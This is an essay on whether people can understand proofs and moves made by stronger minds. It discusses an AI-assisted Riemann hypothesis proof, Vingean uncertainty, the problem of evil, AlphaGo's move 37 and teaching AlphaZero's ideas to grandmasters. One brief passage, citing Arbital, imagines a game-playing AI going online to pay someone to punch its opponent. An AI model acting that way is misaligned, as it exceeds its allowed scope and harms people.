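Stepanov wanted to put an upper limit on the number of solutions certain equations have in a finite number system. He constructed a polynomial that is zero at every solution and so flat there that each solution counts as many zeros. A polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, even counted this way. If each solution counts as 20 zeros and the polynomial has degree 1,000, the equation has at most 50 solutions. Measuring flatness takes calculus because it depends on rates of change. A whole number has no rate of change, so anyone who wanted to use Stepanov's idea on ordinary primes needed a replacement for calculus.

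Alpöge had seen new ideas work in a simplified setting, and he steered the search towards a similar situation for the real problem. The replacement was a chain of transformations called theta lifts. In his account, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Claude suggested using a chain of √X lifts for a sum running up to X, which means a thousand lifts in a row for a sum up to a million. Alpöge expected this line to make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs, then added in brackets, "And yet, what else could it be?" The serious work had taken about six weeks.

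Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". In a footnote he admitted that he was not yet expert in the parts of his own proof that Claude had worked out. He warned that his description of them, which came from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) names higher-rank automorphic forms, an advanced part of number theory, as one subject he hadn't mastered.

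He also said a written version ran to more than 250,000 unreadable pages. Three days later he said this had been a joke, but admitted that the code was full of garbage. He has promised to write the argument up properly.

### The argument over the release

Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University as saying that mathematics is really about the question "why?", and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all". The Fields Medalist Terence Tao appreciated the progress but said that mathematicians had learned "almost nothing mathematically" from it. In The New Indian Express, he compared it to strip-mining, which takes all the fruits and leaves the landscape barren.

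Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, defended Alpöge in a blog post of 23 November, reported in Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*. He wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things", and that now "the work on RH can begin". Borrowing Daniel Litt's image of a library that holds every possible book, he said Alpöge had found the one containing the proof and taken it off the shelf, without claiming to have written it in the usual sense.

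The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Calegari tells his students that understanding is the goal, and nobody on either side thinks the November files provided it. Conrad's complaint is about what an author owes to other people. It has some force, because someone else now has to explain the proof and may get less credit than the person who had a machine produce it. But if Alpöge had waited until he understood everything, other mathematicians would have had to wait too before starting work on the proof. As it was, Rubinstein had a long guide to it within two days.

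Tao's worry is more serious because what he fears has happened before. Thurston, without any help from a computer, drove mathematicians out of a field by proving theorems faster than he explained them. Calegari had written that autumn, in a guest post on Tao's blog, that solving the central problems of a subject doesn't end it, any more than the periodic table ended chemistry. Yet one of his examples in the same post partly supports Tao. Mathematicians announced in the 1980s that they had classified the finite simple groups, the building blocks of a large part of algebra, and completed the work about twenty years later. Interest in the field then fell, though it still had plenty of good questions.

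A proof with the opposite problem appeared on the same day as Alpöge's note. Alessandro Masullo, a former doctoral student of Conrad's, had been working on the hypothesis for almost twelve years without AI. Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted Masullo's unfinished 940-page draft. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reproduces a news report in which Conrad says the draft takes a completely different approach and is credible, without major gaps. Masullo said it was not fit to submit.

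Conrad had spent months examining the draft, but many specialists preferred to wait because an earlier attempt by Masullo had failed. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that substantive gaps remained. So in late November, one proof of the hypothesis was certainly correct even though its author couldn't fully explain it, and the other might have been wrong despite having an author who could presumably explain every page.

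### A plan, ideas and a sense of what matters

The plan of the four-colour proof fits into a few sentences, and a reader who remembers them knows what the computer's thousand hours were for, even though nobody can hold the long list of cases in mind. Alpöge released his files without such a plan. His note gave the general direction, but an outsider who opened one of the 175,187 files had no good way of telling what it contributed.

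Rubinstein has gone furthest towards supplying a plan. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes his 15-step account of the main argument. The argument connects the primes with elliptic curves and theta functions, and one of its central ideas is to construct objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large. For example, a whole number divisible by 2¹⁰⁰ is either zero or at least 2¹⁰⁰, which is more than 10³⁰. If a separate argument shows that the number is smaller than 2¹⁰⁰, it has to be zero. This looks like Stepanov's method again, with divisibility in place of flatness and size in place of degree.

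Someone who knows this much can ask sensible questions, such as where the bound on size comes from. But the outline isn't yet a full explanation. The second version of Rubinstein's guide, dated 22 November, had 265 pages and still relied on 13 unproved assumptions at a central step, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. The computer-checked proof has no such gap. People knew the assumptions were true but couldn't yet say why in ordinary mathematics.

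Mathematicians also wanted ideas that they could use elsewhere. For decades, they had proved theorems that began with "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". They can now drop those words, but that makes them certain of things they mostly believed already. "We really wanted to know why it was true," said James Maynard of Oxford. According to Understanding AI, Tao said in March that mathematicians prized the problem partly because they expected a proof to need a new kind of mathematics, or a new connection between two separate areas. If the link to elliptic curves in Rubinstein's account is such a connection, the proof may contain what they hoped for.

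Some evidence suggests that the method transfers. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the proof to the zeta functions of some larger number systems. A check the next day confirmed that the new code compiles with three outside theorems taken as assumptions, but someone still has to confirm that the assumptions state those theorems correctly. An extension like this would usually be good evidence of understanding by Alison Hills's test. But AI can now produce one too, so it can extend a method to new problems before any person can explain why the method works on the first one.

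The files also don't show which steps matter. The kernel checks the line that contains the main idea the same way it checks a line of routine algebra. A human author knows the difference, partly from having tried things that failed. Tao calls this surrounding knowledge a penumbra and points out that a machine-made proof can pass every test without it. In a talk that year, he divided mathematical work into five stages: producing a proof, verifying it, explaining it, digesting it as a community, and working it into theory and teaching. He thinks AI and Lean speed up the first two but can't do the other three alone.

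A computer can help a little with this problem by checking whether a proof still works without a given step. Anthropic's team removed more than 99% of the original lines without losing any of the main theorems. But a necessary step may not be an interesting one, and a list of necessary steps wouldn't explain how the proof works.

### Too clever, too long or badly written?

A proof can be hard to follow because it is very long or because nobody has written it well. So if people couldn't follow the proof, the reason isn't necessarily that it came from a mind more powerful than theirs. These explanations lead to different predictions.

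If bad writing is the trouble, a good mathematician should be able to make the proof clear without changing its ideas. This has happened with the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. In October OpenAI released a 49-page AI proof of it. Radziwiłł called the company's papers on it horribly written, and a few weeks later he said he had cut the argument to half a page. A reader who had struggled with the 49 pages might easily have blamed the depth of the ideas rather than the writing.

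Other mathematicians have had similar trouble. Superinteressante also reports that in August Youness Lamzouri gave up on a paper by Claude after two hours, saying that it had some merit but was too complicated and "wasn't human". Tim Gowers got a long-winded argument from ChatGPT and asked it to rewrite the argument in the style of an ordinary paper. Bryce Kerr has the AI explain the new ideas first and then tries to fill in the details himself. If a second explanation from the same system helps, the difficulty came at least partly from how the first was written.

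Lean code is hard to read even when the mathematics is familiar. In August Claude wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which people had proved in the 1990s. Anthropic says that it took eleven days and that the only Lean any person wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. To measure how much of the difficulty comes from the form of the proofs, researchers could ask specialists to find the main ideas in that code and in the Riemann code. If the specialists did badly on both, the form would be a large part of the problem. If they did much better on Fermat, the new ideas in the Riemann proof would look more important, although knowing the subject would also help them with Fermat.

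Length is a separate difficulty. If length were the main difficulty, specialists would together understand every part of the proof, but none would understand the whole. The proof of the four-colour theorem is still rather like this. A shorter version from 1997 needs only 633 arrangements of countries, but it also depends on a computer.

The original seventeen million lines clearly overstate the length of the Riemann argument, and the remaining 76,000 may too. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) notes that Mathlib is the original proof's only direct dependency. Filippo Nuccio, a mathematician who looked at the files, thought they contained practically all the number theory of the past fifty years. The files have to build from scratch any of that number theory that Mathlib lacks. A specialist who already knows some of it could skip those parts, much as the reader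 of a research paper doesn't need the textbooks behind it.

A shorter proof isn't always clearer. The version that Anthropic's team wrote for readers is about four times as long as its compact one. Two attempts to put the proof into ordinary mathematical language run to 1,155 and 1,687 pages. People have managed longer proofs, but AI did much of the writing, and no independent person had reviewed either text in full by the end of November.

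Researchers could test whether the ideas themselves are beyond people. Suppose that in a few years there is a clear account of the proof, of reasonable length, and number theorists have studied it carefully. Researchers could give them and the AI altered versions of the theorem and ask where the argument will break, before anyone runs Lean. If the number theorists can follow every line but do no better than guessing, while the AI is nearly always right, they lack something they didn't get from the account. The AI could then try to explain what they missed. If its explanations help, the account left something out. If many different explanations all fail, a gap in concepts becomes much more likely.

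Nobody has run this test, but the early signs are that people can understand the proof. The number √X surprised Alpöge and then seemed to him almost inevitable, which is how people often react to a good idea they missed. Jonathan Keating of Oxford similarly says of the quasi-Riemann proof, in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, that other people had toyed with many of its ingredients but perhaps lacked "the courage or the foresight or the mental capacity to put together" all of them. A mind can be much better than ours at combining ideas and still produce combinations we can follow. Defector reports that Fields medallists were starting to understand the Riemann proof within two weeks.

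Those two weeks may have covered only the easy parts, though. Claude also did much of the shortening and explaining of its own proof, so the speed of that work is weak evidence of what people could have done alone.

A good account of the proof would also tell us almost nothing about how Claude came to suggest a chain of √X lifts, though it could show why that length is right. Similarly, mathematicians can explain Ramanujan's mock theta functions but not how he came up with them.

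## Can a weaker mind predict a stronger one, or judge a choice it cannot explain?

Alpöge worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis for weeks, and the chain of √X lifts still surprised him. A short argument suggests that a weaker mind can never foresee a stronger one's every step. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making the moves they predicted. Hardly anyone can play that well, so few people could predict all its moves. Even its programmers couldn't, because they were much weaker players than the machine.

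The idea goes back to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In 1962, in his last year of high school, he planned a story about the first man whose mind is linked directly to a computer. Vinge recalls in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* that the plot included earlier experiments on a chimpanzee. He wrote the chimpanzee story first, and the editor John W. Campbell bought it for the magazine *Analog*. Vinge still meant to write the story about the man, which he considered the important one. When he later tried something similar, Campbell sent a rejection letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

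Campbell argued that an author would have to work out what someone much cleverer than himself would think. That requirement is too strict for characters who are merely quicker than the author. Arthur Conan Doyle could spend a week on a deduction that Sherlock Holmes makes in seconds, and he could choose the solution first and plant the clues afterwards. But no amount of extra time helps when the character needs an idea that the author would never have.

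### Does the argument prove that prediction is impossible?

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues by contradiction that no person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. A superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person. If someone could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition.

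Someone who can predict a decision can also make it, but only if the prediction comes in time. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million chess positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. A person following its program with pencil and paper, at one position a minute, would need about 68,000 years to work out a single move. They would get the right move, but only long after they had run out of time and lost the game. A reader's comment on *Vinge's Principle*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, raises this objection. The article says only that the designers of such a program give up the ability to predict its moves "without machine aid".

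The proof's next step is that anyone who can make the same decisions as a stronger mind must be as smart as that mind. This fails for someone who has a copy of the stronger mind. A beginner with a second Deep Blue could use it to find out the first one's moves in advance, as long as both machines choose the same move in the same position. She could even win tournaments with those moves without learning anything about chess. If we count the copy as part of her mind, she is no longer the weaker mind that the proof was about.

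So the argument establishes something narrower. If a machine plays better than a person who has the same time and no help, she must get at least one of its moves wrong. She might get most of them right. Even the beginner watching the queen sacrifice could predict that the rook would take the queen, because there was no other legal move. Suppose that she can predict each move with 90% accuracy. Over a forty-move game she has only about a 1.5% chance of getting them all right, and the four or so that she misses may be the ones that win. Yampolskiy allows for partial success of this kind. He claims only that nobody can predict a superintelligence "precisely and consistently", and accepts that statistical forecasts can do better than chance. (A theorem by the AI researcher Shane Legg sets a different sort of limit, which depends on how complex the predictor is.)

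### Knowing the result but not the moves

Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they knew it would play to win because they had written its rules for choosing moves. As a chess program gets stronger, a weaker player becomes less sure of its next move and more sure that it will win. This combination is called Vingean uncertainty.

Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) asks what it means to believe that Kasparov is a better chess player than an ordinary grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their moves apart. To guess either man's next move, he would look for the best move he could find, so his guess would be the same for both. His belief affects only his forecast of the result, which is that Kasparov will probably beat Mr. G.

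His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He confidently predicts that the car will reach the airport, though he can't predict whether it will turn left or right at any junction. He can make this prediction without knowing where the journey starts, but he must know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city.

Yudkowsky found this remarkable, because people normally predict where something will end up by following it step by step, as astronomers do with planets. One of his readers replied that it wasn't strange. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature weeks ahead, but not when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The thermostat turns the heating on whenever the room gets too cold, so the temperature stays the same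 even though the timing varies.

I think we can predict that Kasparov will win without any special explanation, because his track record is enough as long as he is trying to win. A chess master playing her six-year-old daughter may lose on purpose, and then a prediction based on her rating would be wrong.

We can sometimes predict part of what an agent will do without knowing its final goal. Suppose explorers found a huge alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. They could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently, and that something intelligent had designed the machine, without knowing what the electricity was for. Yampolskiy quotes a bolder prediction of this sort by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. This seems much less certain than the prediction that Deep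 Blue would try to win, since nobody has ever observed a superintelligence, but it has some basis because more energy and material would help with almost any large project.

### Same forecasts, opposite expectations

Another of Yudkowsky's readers suggested that a pinball machine was just like Kasparov, because nobody can predict the bounces but everyone knows that the ball will end up in the hole at the bottom. A third reader pointed out an important difference. If you knew the chances of the ball going left or right at each bumper, you could work out from those alone that it would reach the bottom, but you couldn't work out that Kasparov would win just from the chances of each of his moves.

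To see why, suppose that before each of Deep Blue's moves, you assign a probability to every legal move. A second player, RandomBlue, picks each of its moves at random, using the probabilities you would assign to Deep Blue's moves in the same position. Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) introduced this thought experiment with Kasparov instead of Deep Blue.

In any position, you make the same forecast for both players. If you think there is a 30% chance that Deep Blue will take your knight, there is a 30% chance that RandomBlue will. Yet you expect Deep Blue to beat you easily, while you may well beat RandomBlue.

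This can happen even when your forecasts of queen sacrifices are calibrated, meaning that when you call one 1% likely, it happens 1% of the time. Suppose you always give a queen sacrifice a 1% chance, and Deep Blue sacrifices its queen about once in a hundred moves. RandomBlue will sacrifice its queen just as often, but it will do so at random instead of choosing positions where the sacrifice works, as Deep Blue does.

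An unexpected move should therefore change your mind in opposite directions, depending on which program plays it. Deep Blue plays the move it rates highest, so if it plays one you thought was poor, it has probably found something you missed. When RandomBlue plays a move you thought was poor, the move probably is poor, and you can expect to win sooner.

Surprising moves alone don't show that an opponent is strong. As one reader noted, an opponent who picks legal moves at random is also very hard to predict, and each absurd move makes you more confident that you will win.

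An ideal reasoner, who could work out everything that follows from the rules, could not make the same forecasts of both players' moves and still expect different results. Suppose a player chooses left or right twice, and only one of the four routes wins. The ideal reasoner works out that the winning route is left and then right. If he thinks each choice is 50–50, whoever is playing, he has to give every player a one-in-four chance of winning. If he thinks an expert has a 90% chance of winning, he also has to think there is a 90% chance that she will go left and then right.

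Someone who can't work out which route wins, however, can think that each of the expert's choices is 50–50 and still expect her to win nine times out of ten, because he trusts her to know the route. He would expect a player who chose by tossing a coin to win only one time in four. Chess is like this game, but with many more choices. The rules determine which positions are winning, but no person can follow them far enough to find out. Knowing something about the player can therefore improve a forecast of the result, even if it doesn't improve the forecast of any single move.

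The simpler explanation of the drive to the airport is that the passenger doesn't know the streets and couldn't work them out by thinking harder. Even an ideal reasoner who had never seen a map of the city could be sure of the destination without being sure of any of the turns.

One comment on Yudkowsky's essay suggests a way to measure how well people can predict a stronger player. If Kasparov wrote down how likely he was to play each move, a lottery player that drew its moves from those probabilities would be extremely strong. A teacher could therefore build lottery players from different pupils' forecasts of Kasparov's moves and have them play each other. The pupil whose lottery player won most often would probably best understand when Kasparov's unusual moves work.

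### Tic-tac-toe and the air conditioner

In a simple enough game, a stronger mind has no advantage. A child who knows the basic strategy for tic-tac-toe can force a draw against any opponent, even a superintelligence. She may not be able to predict its exact moves, since several may be equally good.

Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* uses the example to introduce the opposite case, an agent that is "cognitively uncontainable" because people can't think of all the strategies it might use. The child knows every possible tic-tac-toe strategy, but the article warns that a tic-tac-toe player might still become uncontainable if it could act outside the game. For instance, it could get onto the internet and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent in the face.

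An agent can also be uncontainable without being stronger than we are. It may search among possibilities that people find hard to think about and come up with strange plans that mostly fail. According to Arbital, most stories about AI programs doing surprising things are of this kind. So we can't conclude that a player is better than us because it surprises us, even though the imitation argument shows that a better player must sometimes do so.

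In a stronger form of uncontainability, people wouldn't recognise the winning strategy even if they saw it. Someone in the eleventh century might understand a plan to cool a house with water from a nearby river, but a sketch of an air conditioner would show them a sealed loop of pipe with a pump in it, and nothing cold going in. The machine works because a liquid absorbs heat when it evaporates and releases it when it condenses. It makes the liquid evaporate indoors, then compresses the vapour so that it condenses outdoors. Someone who didn't know these facts couldn't tell the sketch from a drawing of a machine that does nothing.

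In Arbital's example, nobody runs the machine or explains it. If somebody ran it, the householder would feel the cold air and could tell that it worked without knowing why. Given enough time, somebody could probably explain it to him too. In the Lightspeed interview *Vernor Vinge*, Vinge says that Mark Twain could get used to our century in a day or two, but nobody could ever explain it to a goldfish. An eleventh-century householder would need longer than Twain, because he would have to learn about pressure and heat first, but he is much more like Twain than like the goldfish. The air conditioner is a good example of a solution that people can't recognise in advance, but it doesn't show that its designers had more powerful minds.

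We should expect fewer such surprises in subjects we know well. Yampolskiy quotes arguments on both sides. People in the tenth century could not have foreseen what people in the twentieth would be able to do, although their brains were much the same, and it would be odd if ours were the first generation with nothing important left to learn. On the other hand, chemists know their subject well enough to be confident that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. We have less reason to be that confident about human psychology, because what can influence people has often surprised them.

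### Rowe's fawn and Wykstra's infant

Often the weaker mind has to judge a choice the stronger one has already made. Philosophers of religion have argued about this for decades, because many of them want to know whether suffering that seems pointless is evidence against God.

In 1979 the American philosopher William Rowe described a fawn caught in a forest fire. It is horribly burned and lies in agony for several days before it dies. An all-powerful and all-knowing being could have prevented this suffering. A perfectly good one would have, unless preventing it meant losing some greater good or allowing something at least as bad. We can't think of any good that required the fawn to suffer. Rowe admitted that this doesn't prove there is no such good, but he thought it reasonable to conclude that there is none, and therefore that no all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good being exists.

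Stephen Wykstra replied in 1984 that we can't so easily conclude that there is no reason just because we don't see one. Failing to see something is evidence that it isn't there only if we would probably have seen it if it were. Alvin Plantinga later gave the example of looking into a tent. If you don't see a St Bernard, there probably isn't one inside, but if you don't see any midges, there may still be plenty.

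Wykstra thought God's reasons would be more like the midges. If God exists, he argued, we are about as likely to grasp most of God's purposes as a one-month-old infant is to grasp its parents' purposes for the pains they let it suffer. The infant feels the doctor's needle but can't know about vaccines. If it could reason, it should not conclude that its parents have no good reason for holding it still.

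Rowe answered that the comparison with parents also works against Wykstra. When loving parents have to let a child suffer for reasons it can't understand, they stay with it and comfort it. But many people who suffer terribly have no sense that God is near them. This is a good reply, because even an infant who can't judge its parents' medical reasons can tell whether they are holding it.

A more general objection is that Wykstra's reply could excuse anything. If suffering that we can't explain never counts against God's goodness, it is hard to see what could. An incompetent general could use the same defence after every defeat by telling his soldiers that they couldn't understand his plan. Michael Almeida and Graham Oppy added in 2003 that the defence seems to undermine ordinary morality. If any suffering might serve some good that we can't see, we might wonder whether we ought to prevent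 it.

### How much a missing reason should count

Wykstra was making a point about evidence, so a little probability theory can show how far it goes. Let q be the chance that a choice is good, judged before anyone looks for the reason. It might come from the chooser's track record, for example. Let s be the chance that you would see the reason for the choice if there were one. If you never imagine a good reason where there is none, then

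P(good | no reason seen) = q(1 − s) / (q(1 − s) + 1 − q)

Suppose a chess master makes 1,000 moves and 99% of them are good, so q is 0.99. A beginner sees the reason for only a tenth of the good ones, so s is 0.1. Of the 990 good moves, he understands 99 and is baffled by 891. He is also baffled by all 10 bad moves. So 891 of the 901 moves that baffle him are good, which is about 99%, and his failure to see the reason for a move should hardly affect his trust in it.

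Suppose a strong club player watches a stranger whose moves are good half the time, and she can see the reason for 90% of the good ones. In 1,000 moves, 50 of the 500 good ones and all 500 bad ones would baffle her. The chance that a baffling move is good is then 50 in 550, or about 9%.

The two numbers have different effects. If the club player watched the master instead, a baffling move would still have a 91% chance of being good. If the beginner watched the stranger, the chance would be 47%, barely lower than before he looked. So the higher s is, the stronger Rowe's inference is and the weaker Wykstra's reply. They disagree largely about how high s is when the chooser is God.

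The formula also partly answers the objection that Wykstra's reply excuses anything. Even if s is zero, the chance that the choice is good stays at q and does not rise. Saying that someone's reasons are too deep for you to understand can preserve existing trust but cannot create it, so the soldiers are entitled to ask what their general has done to deserve their trust.

The defence goes wrong when people also use it to protect q. If the general counts his victories as evidence of skill and his defeats as part of a hidden plan, nothing that happens can lower his soldiers' opinion of him, so his victories shouldn't raise it either. This problem is more serious in theology than in chess. A chess player's results are usually clear even when her moves are baffling, but events in the world, including what happens to the fawn, are a large part of the evidence about whether God is good.

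Many baffling choices can together be strong evidence against someone's judgment, even if each one is only weak evidence. Suppose a guru makes fifty decisions and you can't see the reason for any of them. If she had a good reason for a decision, you would have a 10% chance of seeing it. Compare the theory that she has good reasons for all fifty with the theory that she has none for any. Each baffling decision multiplies the odds in her favour by 0.9, and 0.9⁵⁰ is about 0.005. If you began 99% sure she had good reasons, you should end up only about 34% sure.

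That calculation assumes that you have a separate chance of understanding each decision. If all fifty depend on one idea that you don't have, you will miss every reason and learn almost nothing new from the last forty-nine failures. Wykstra's infant can't see the reason for any of its injections because it knows nothing about medicine. So listing more fawns strengthens Rowe's case only if we would have a separate chance of seeing the reason for each fawn's suffering.

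Outside theology, we can often estimate s. A pupil could write down which of his teacher's moves baffle him during a game, and find out afterwards which of them were good. If nine out of ten of her good moves had baffled him, he would know that his bafflement means very little. He shouldn't assume a low s just because he admires her.

### Move 37

In March 2016, professional Go players had to judge a move that came without an explanation. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. AlphaGo, a program made by Google's AI company DeepMind, was playing a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge.

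Players call this a shoulder hit and normally use it to press an opponent's stones down towards the edge, where they are worth less. Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match* explains that AlphaGo's move was so far from the edge that it seemed to give Lee territory instead of limiting him. Even experienced professionals struggled to explain it.

Google put the chance that a human would play the move at 1 in 10,000. That figure is a forecast of human play, much like the forecasts behind RandomBlue, and doesn't measure how good the move was. If a player had picked the move at random, using the probabilities in such a forecast, it would very likely have been a mistake. But AlphaGo chose it after searching ahead, so there was a good chance that it had found something people would miss.

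When AlphaGo played move 37, spectators could judge it by its record. According to DeepMind, it had beaten the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 the previous October, and it had beaten Lee in the first game the day before. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose spectators took this record to mean that 95% of its moves were good. A beginner who sees the reason for 5% of good moves, but not for move 37, should still be about 95% sure that it was good. A professional who sees the reason for 80% of good moves, but not for this one, should be only 79% sure, because she usually understands good moves.

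But a professional may see the reason for fewer than 80% of AlphaGo's good moves. She learned to understand the moves of other people, who have studied the same openings and sayings. AlphaGo had also learned by playing against itself, so more of its good moves were likely to fall outside that tradition. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) describes a later game in which AlphaGo played six stones in a row along the second line for only four points of territory. Go players have a saying that there is only defeat on the second line, but AlphaGo went on to reach a winning position. If a professional would see the reason for only 30% of AlphaGo's good moves, she should be 93% sure that move 37 was good.

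The professionals saw no reason for move 37, and they also saw a reason against it, which the formula leaves out. To account for that, a professional needs to compare how often AlphaGo's good moves look wrong to her with how often its bad moves do. If 5% of its good moves and 80% of its bad ones look wrong to her, her trust in the move should fall from 95% to about 54%. So it was reasonable for the commentators to hesitate.

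The move's purpose became clearer as the game went on. The stone linked distant parts of the board and helped several weak groups at once. The American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016) reports that Lee felt he had never been ahead. DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, said AlphaGo had been confident from the midpoint, when the professional commentators still couldn't tell who was winning.

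A later program's analysis is better evidence that move 37 was good than AlphaGo's victory is, because a strong player can win despite a mistake. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) gives an analysis by the program KataGo, which would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move. KataGo's analysis is still valuable, although Lantz reports in *go lives* that the Korean grandmaster Shin Jinseo beat the program 2–1 in 2026 with a two-stone handicap, which is worth roughly one extra move at the start.

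The fourth game shows the risk of trusting every strange move by a strong player. AlphaGo was ahead when Lee found a surprising reply at move 78, which Google also rated as a 1-in-10,000 choice for a human. Commentators called it brilliant, though Go Magic says that much stronger programs have since found that it shouldn't have worked. It worked because AlphaGo answered badly at move 79, which Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) names as the mistake. Hassabis said during the game that AlphaGo had put its chance of winning at about 70% at that point, and that the estimate collapsed only around move 87. AlphaGo's estimate was therefore wrong for several moves, though the same level of confidence had been justified in the second game.

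Move 79 would have misled someone who had learned from move 37 to trust whatever AlphaGo did. The program's record up to then was excellent, but it included few positions like the one Lee had created. A spectator could sensibly have used a high q for AlphaGo's quiet moves in the opening and a lower one for its replies in a complicated fight that nobody had seen it handle. The fifth game was harder to judge. The American professional Michael Redmond thought AlphaGo's move 48 looked like a mistake similar to the one in the fourth game, but AlphaGo played very well afterwards and won.

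## Can a stronger mind's methods be taught to a weaker one?

The professionals who watched AlphaGo understood the purpose of move 37 only after seeing the rest of the game. Learning to find such moves oneself is harder. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can do so in chess. They used DeepMind's later program AlphaZero, which became stronger than any person by playing against itself, without studying human games. They searched the program for ideas that people didn't seem to have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

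Teaching requires some shared ideas, and the program and its pupils have many. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that they could detect many human chess concepts in the program's network. The overlap may shrink deeper inside such networks. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied a different program that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human ideas, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% from deeper layers. The deeper layers may work with ideas that people lack, or they may just drop information that the program no longer needs for choosing a move.

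### How the researchers found AlphaZero's ideas

AlphaZero's network turns a chess position into long lists of numbers, one for each layer. In one of the layers that Schut and colleagues studied, the list has 16,384 numbers. They assumed that an idea corresponds to a set of weights, v, on the numbers in a list, z. The strength of the idea in a position is then

v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + v₃z₃ + …

To find the weights, they compared a line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected. They looked for weights that gave the preferred line a higher score at every step, or a lower score if AlphaZero seemed to be avoiding something. Many sets of weights met this condition, so they chose the one with the smallest total size, which leaves most of the weights at zero. They used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, hoping to find ideas the program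 had learned late.

This produced far too many candidates. Some were ideas that people already had, and others applied to only one position. So the researchers first tried teaching each idea to an earlier version of AlphaZero, which picked the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrated the idea. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. Copies trained on positions chosen for an idea learned much more than copies trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

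Schut and colleagues next filtered the ideas for novelty. They tried to rebuild each idea's weights from patterns in AlphaZero's games, and then from the same number of patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept an idea only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match. This test removed another 27.1%. Between 17 and 18 of every 1,000 candidates survived both filters.

### Four grandmasters and thirteen ideas

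Each grandmaster worked on three or four ideas. They first chose moves in a set of positions without help. Then they saw the same positions with the lines AlphaZero preferred, but the ideas were not named or explained in words. Finally, they chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same ideas.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
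| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives the last score as 44%. Together, the four improved from 25% to 47%. They did better on eight of the thirteen ideas, the same on three and worse on two.

In one position, White had a bishop to bring into play on the ninth move. The grandmaster put it on a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, where a black pawn could chase it away, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The only effect of this seemingly pointless detour was that the black pawn had advanced one square, in front of where Black's king was about to go.

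A few moves later, White's queen captures a pawn in the centre. Black's knight jumps away and exposes the queen to a bishop. White gives up the queen for the knight and the bishop. Beginners learn that a queen is worth nine points and a knight and bishop six together, so this is normally a terrible trade. But the pawn's advance has weakened the shelter around Black's king, and White comes out ahead. If the pawn had not advanced, the same sacrifice would lose.

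A strong player can follow every step of that explanation. The grandmaster who studied the idea behind this position found none of the four moves before the lesson and two of four afterwards. But Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear what the positions illustrating this idea have in common. The grandmaster seems to have learned something that neither he nor the researchers could put into words, so he may have got better at finding such moves without fully understanding why they work.

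The study had no control group for the grandmasters. The researchers compared programs that studied chosen positions with programs that studied random ones, but they didn't do the same with people. So the grandmasters may only have learned to look for strange, slow moves in general. Schut and colleagues accept this is possible, though they think top players look for such moves anyway. The later positions may also have been easier, since each grandmaster saw only a dozen or so.

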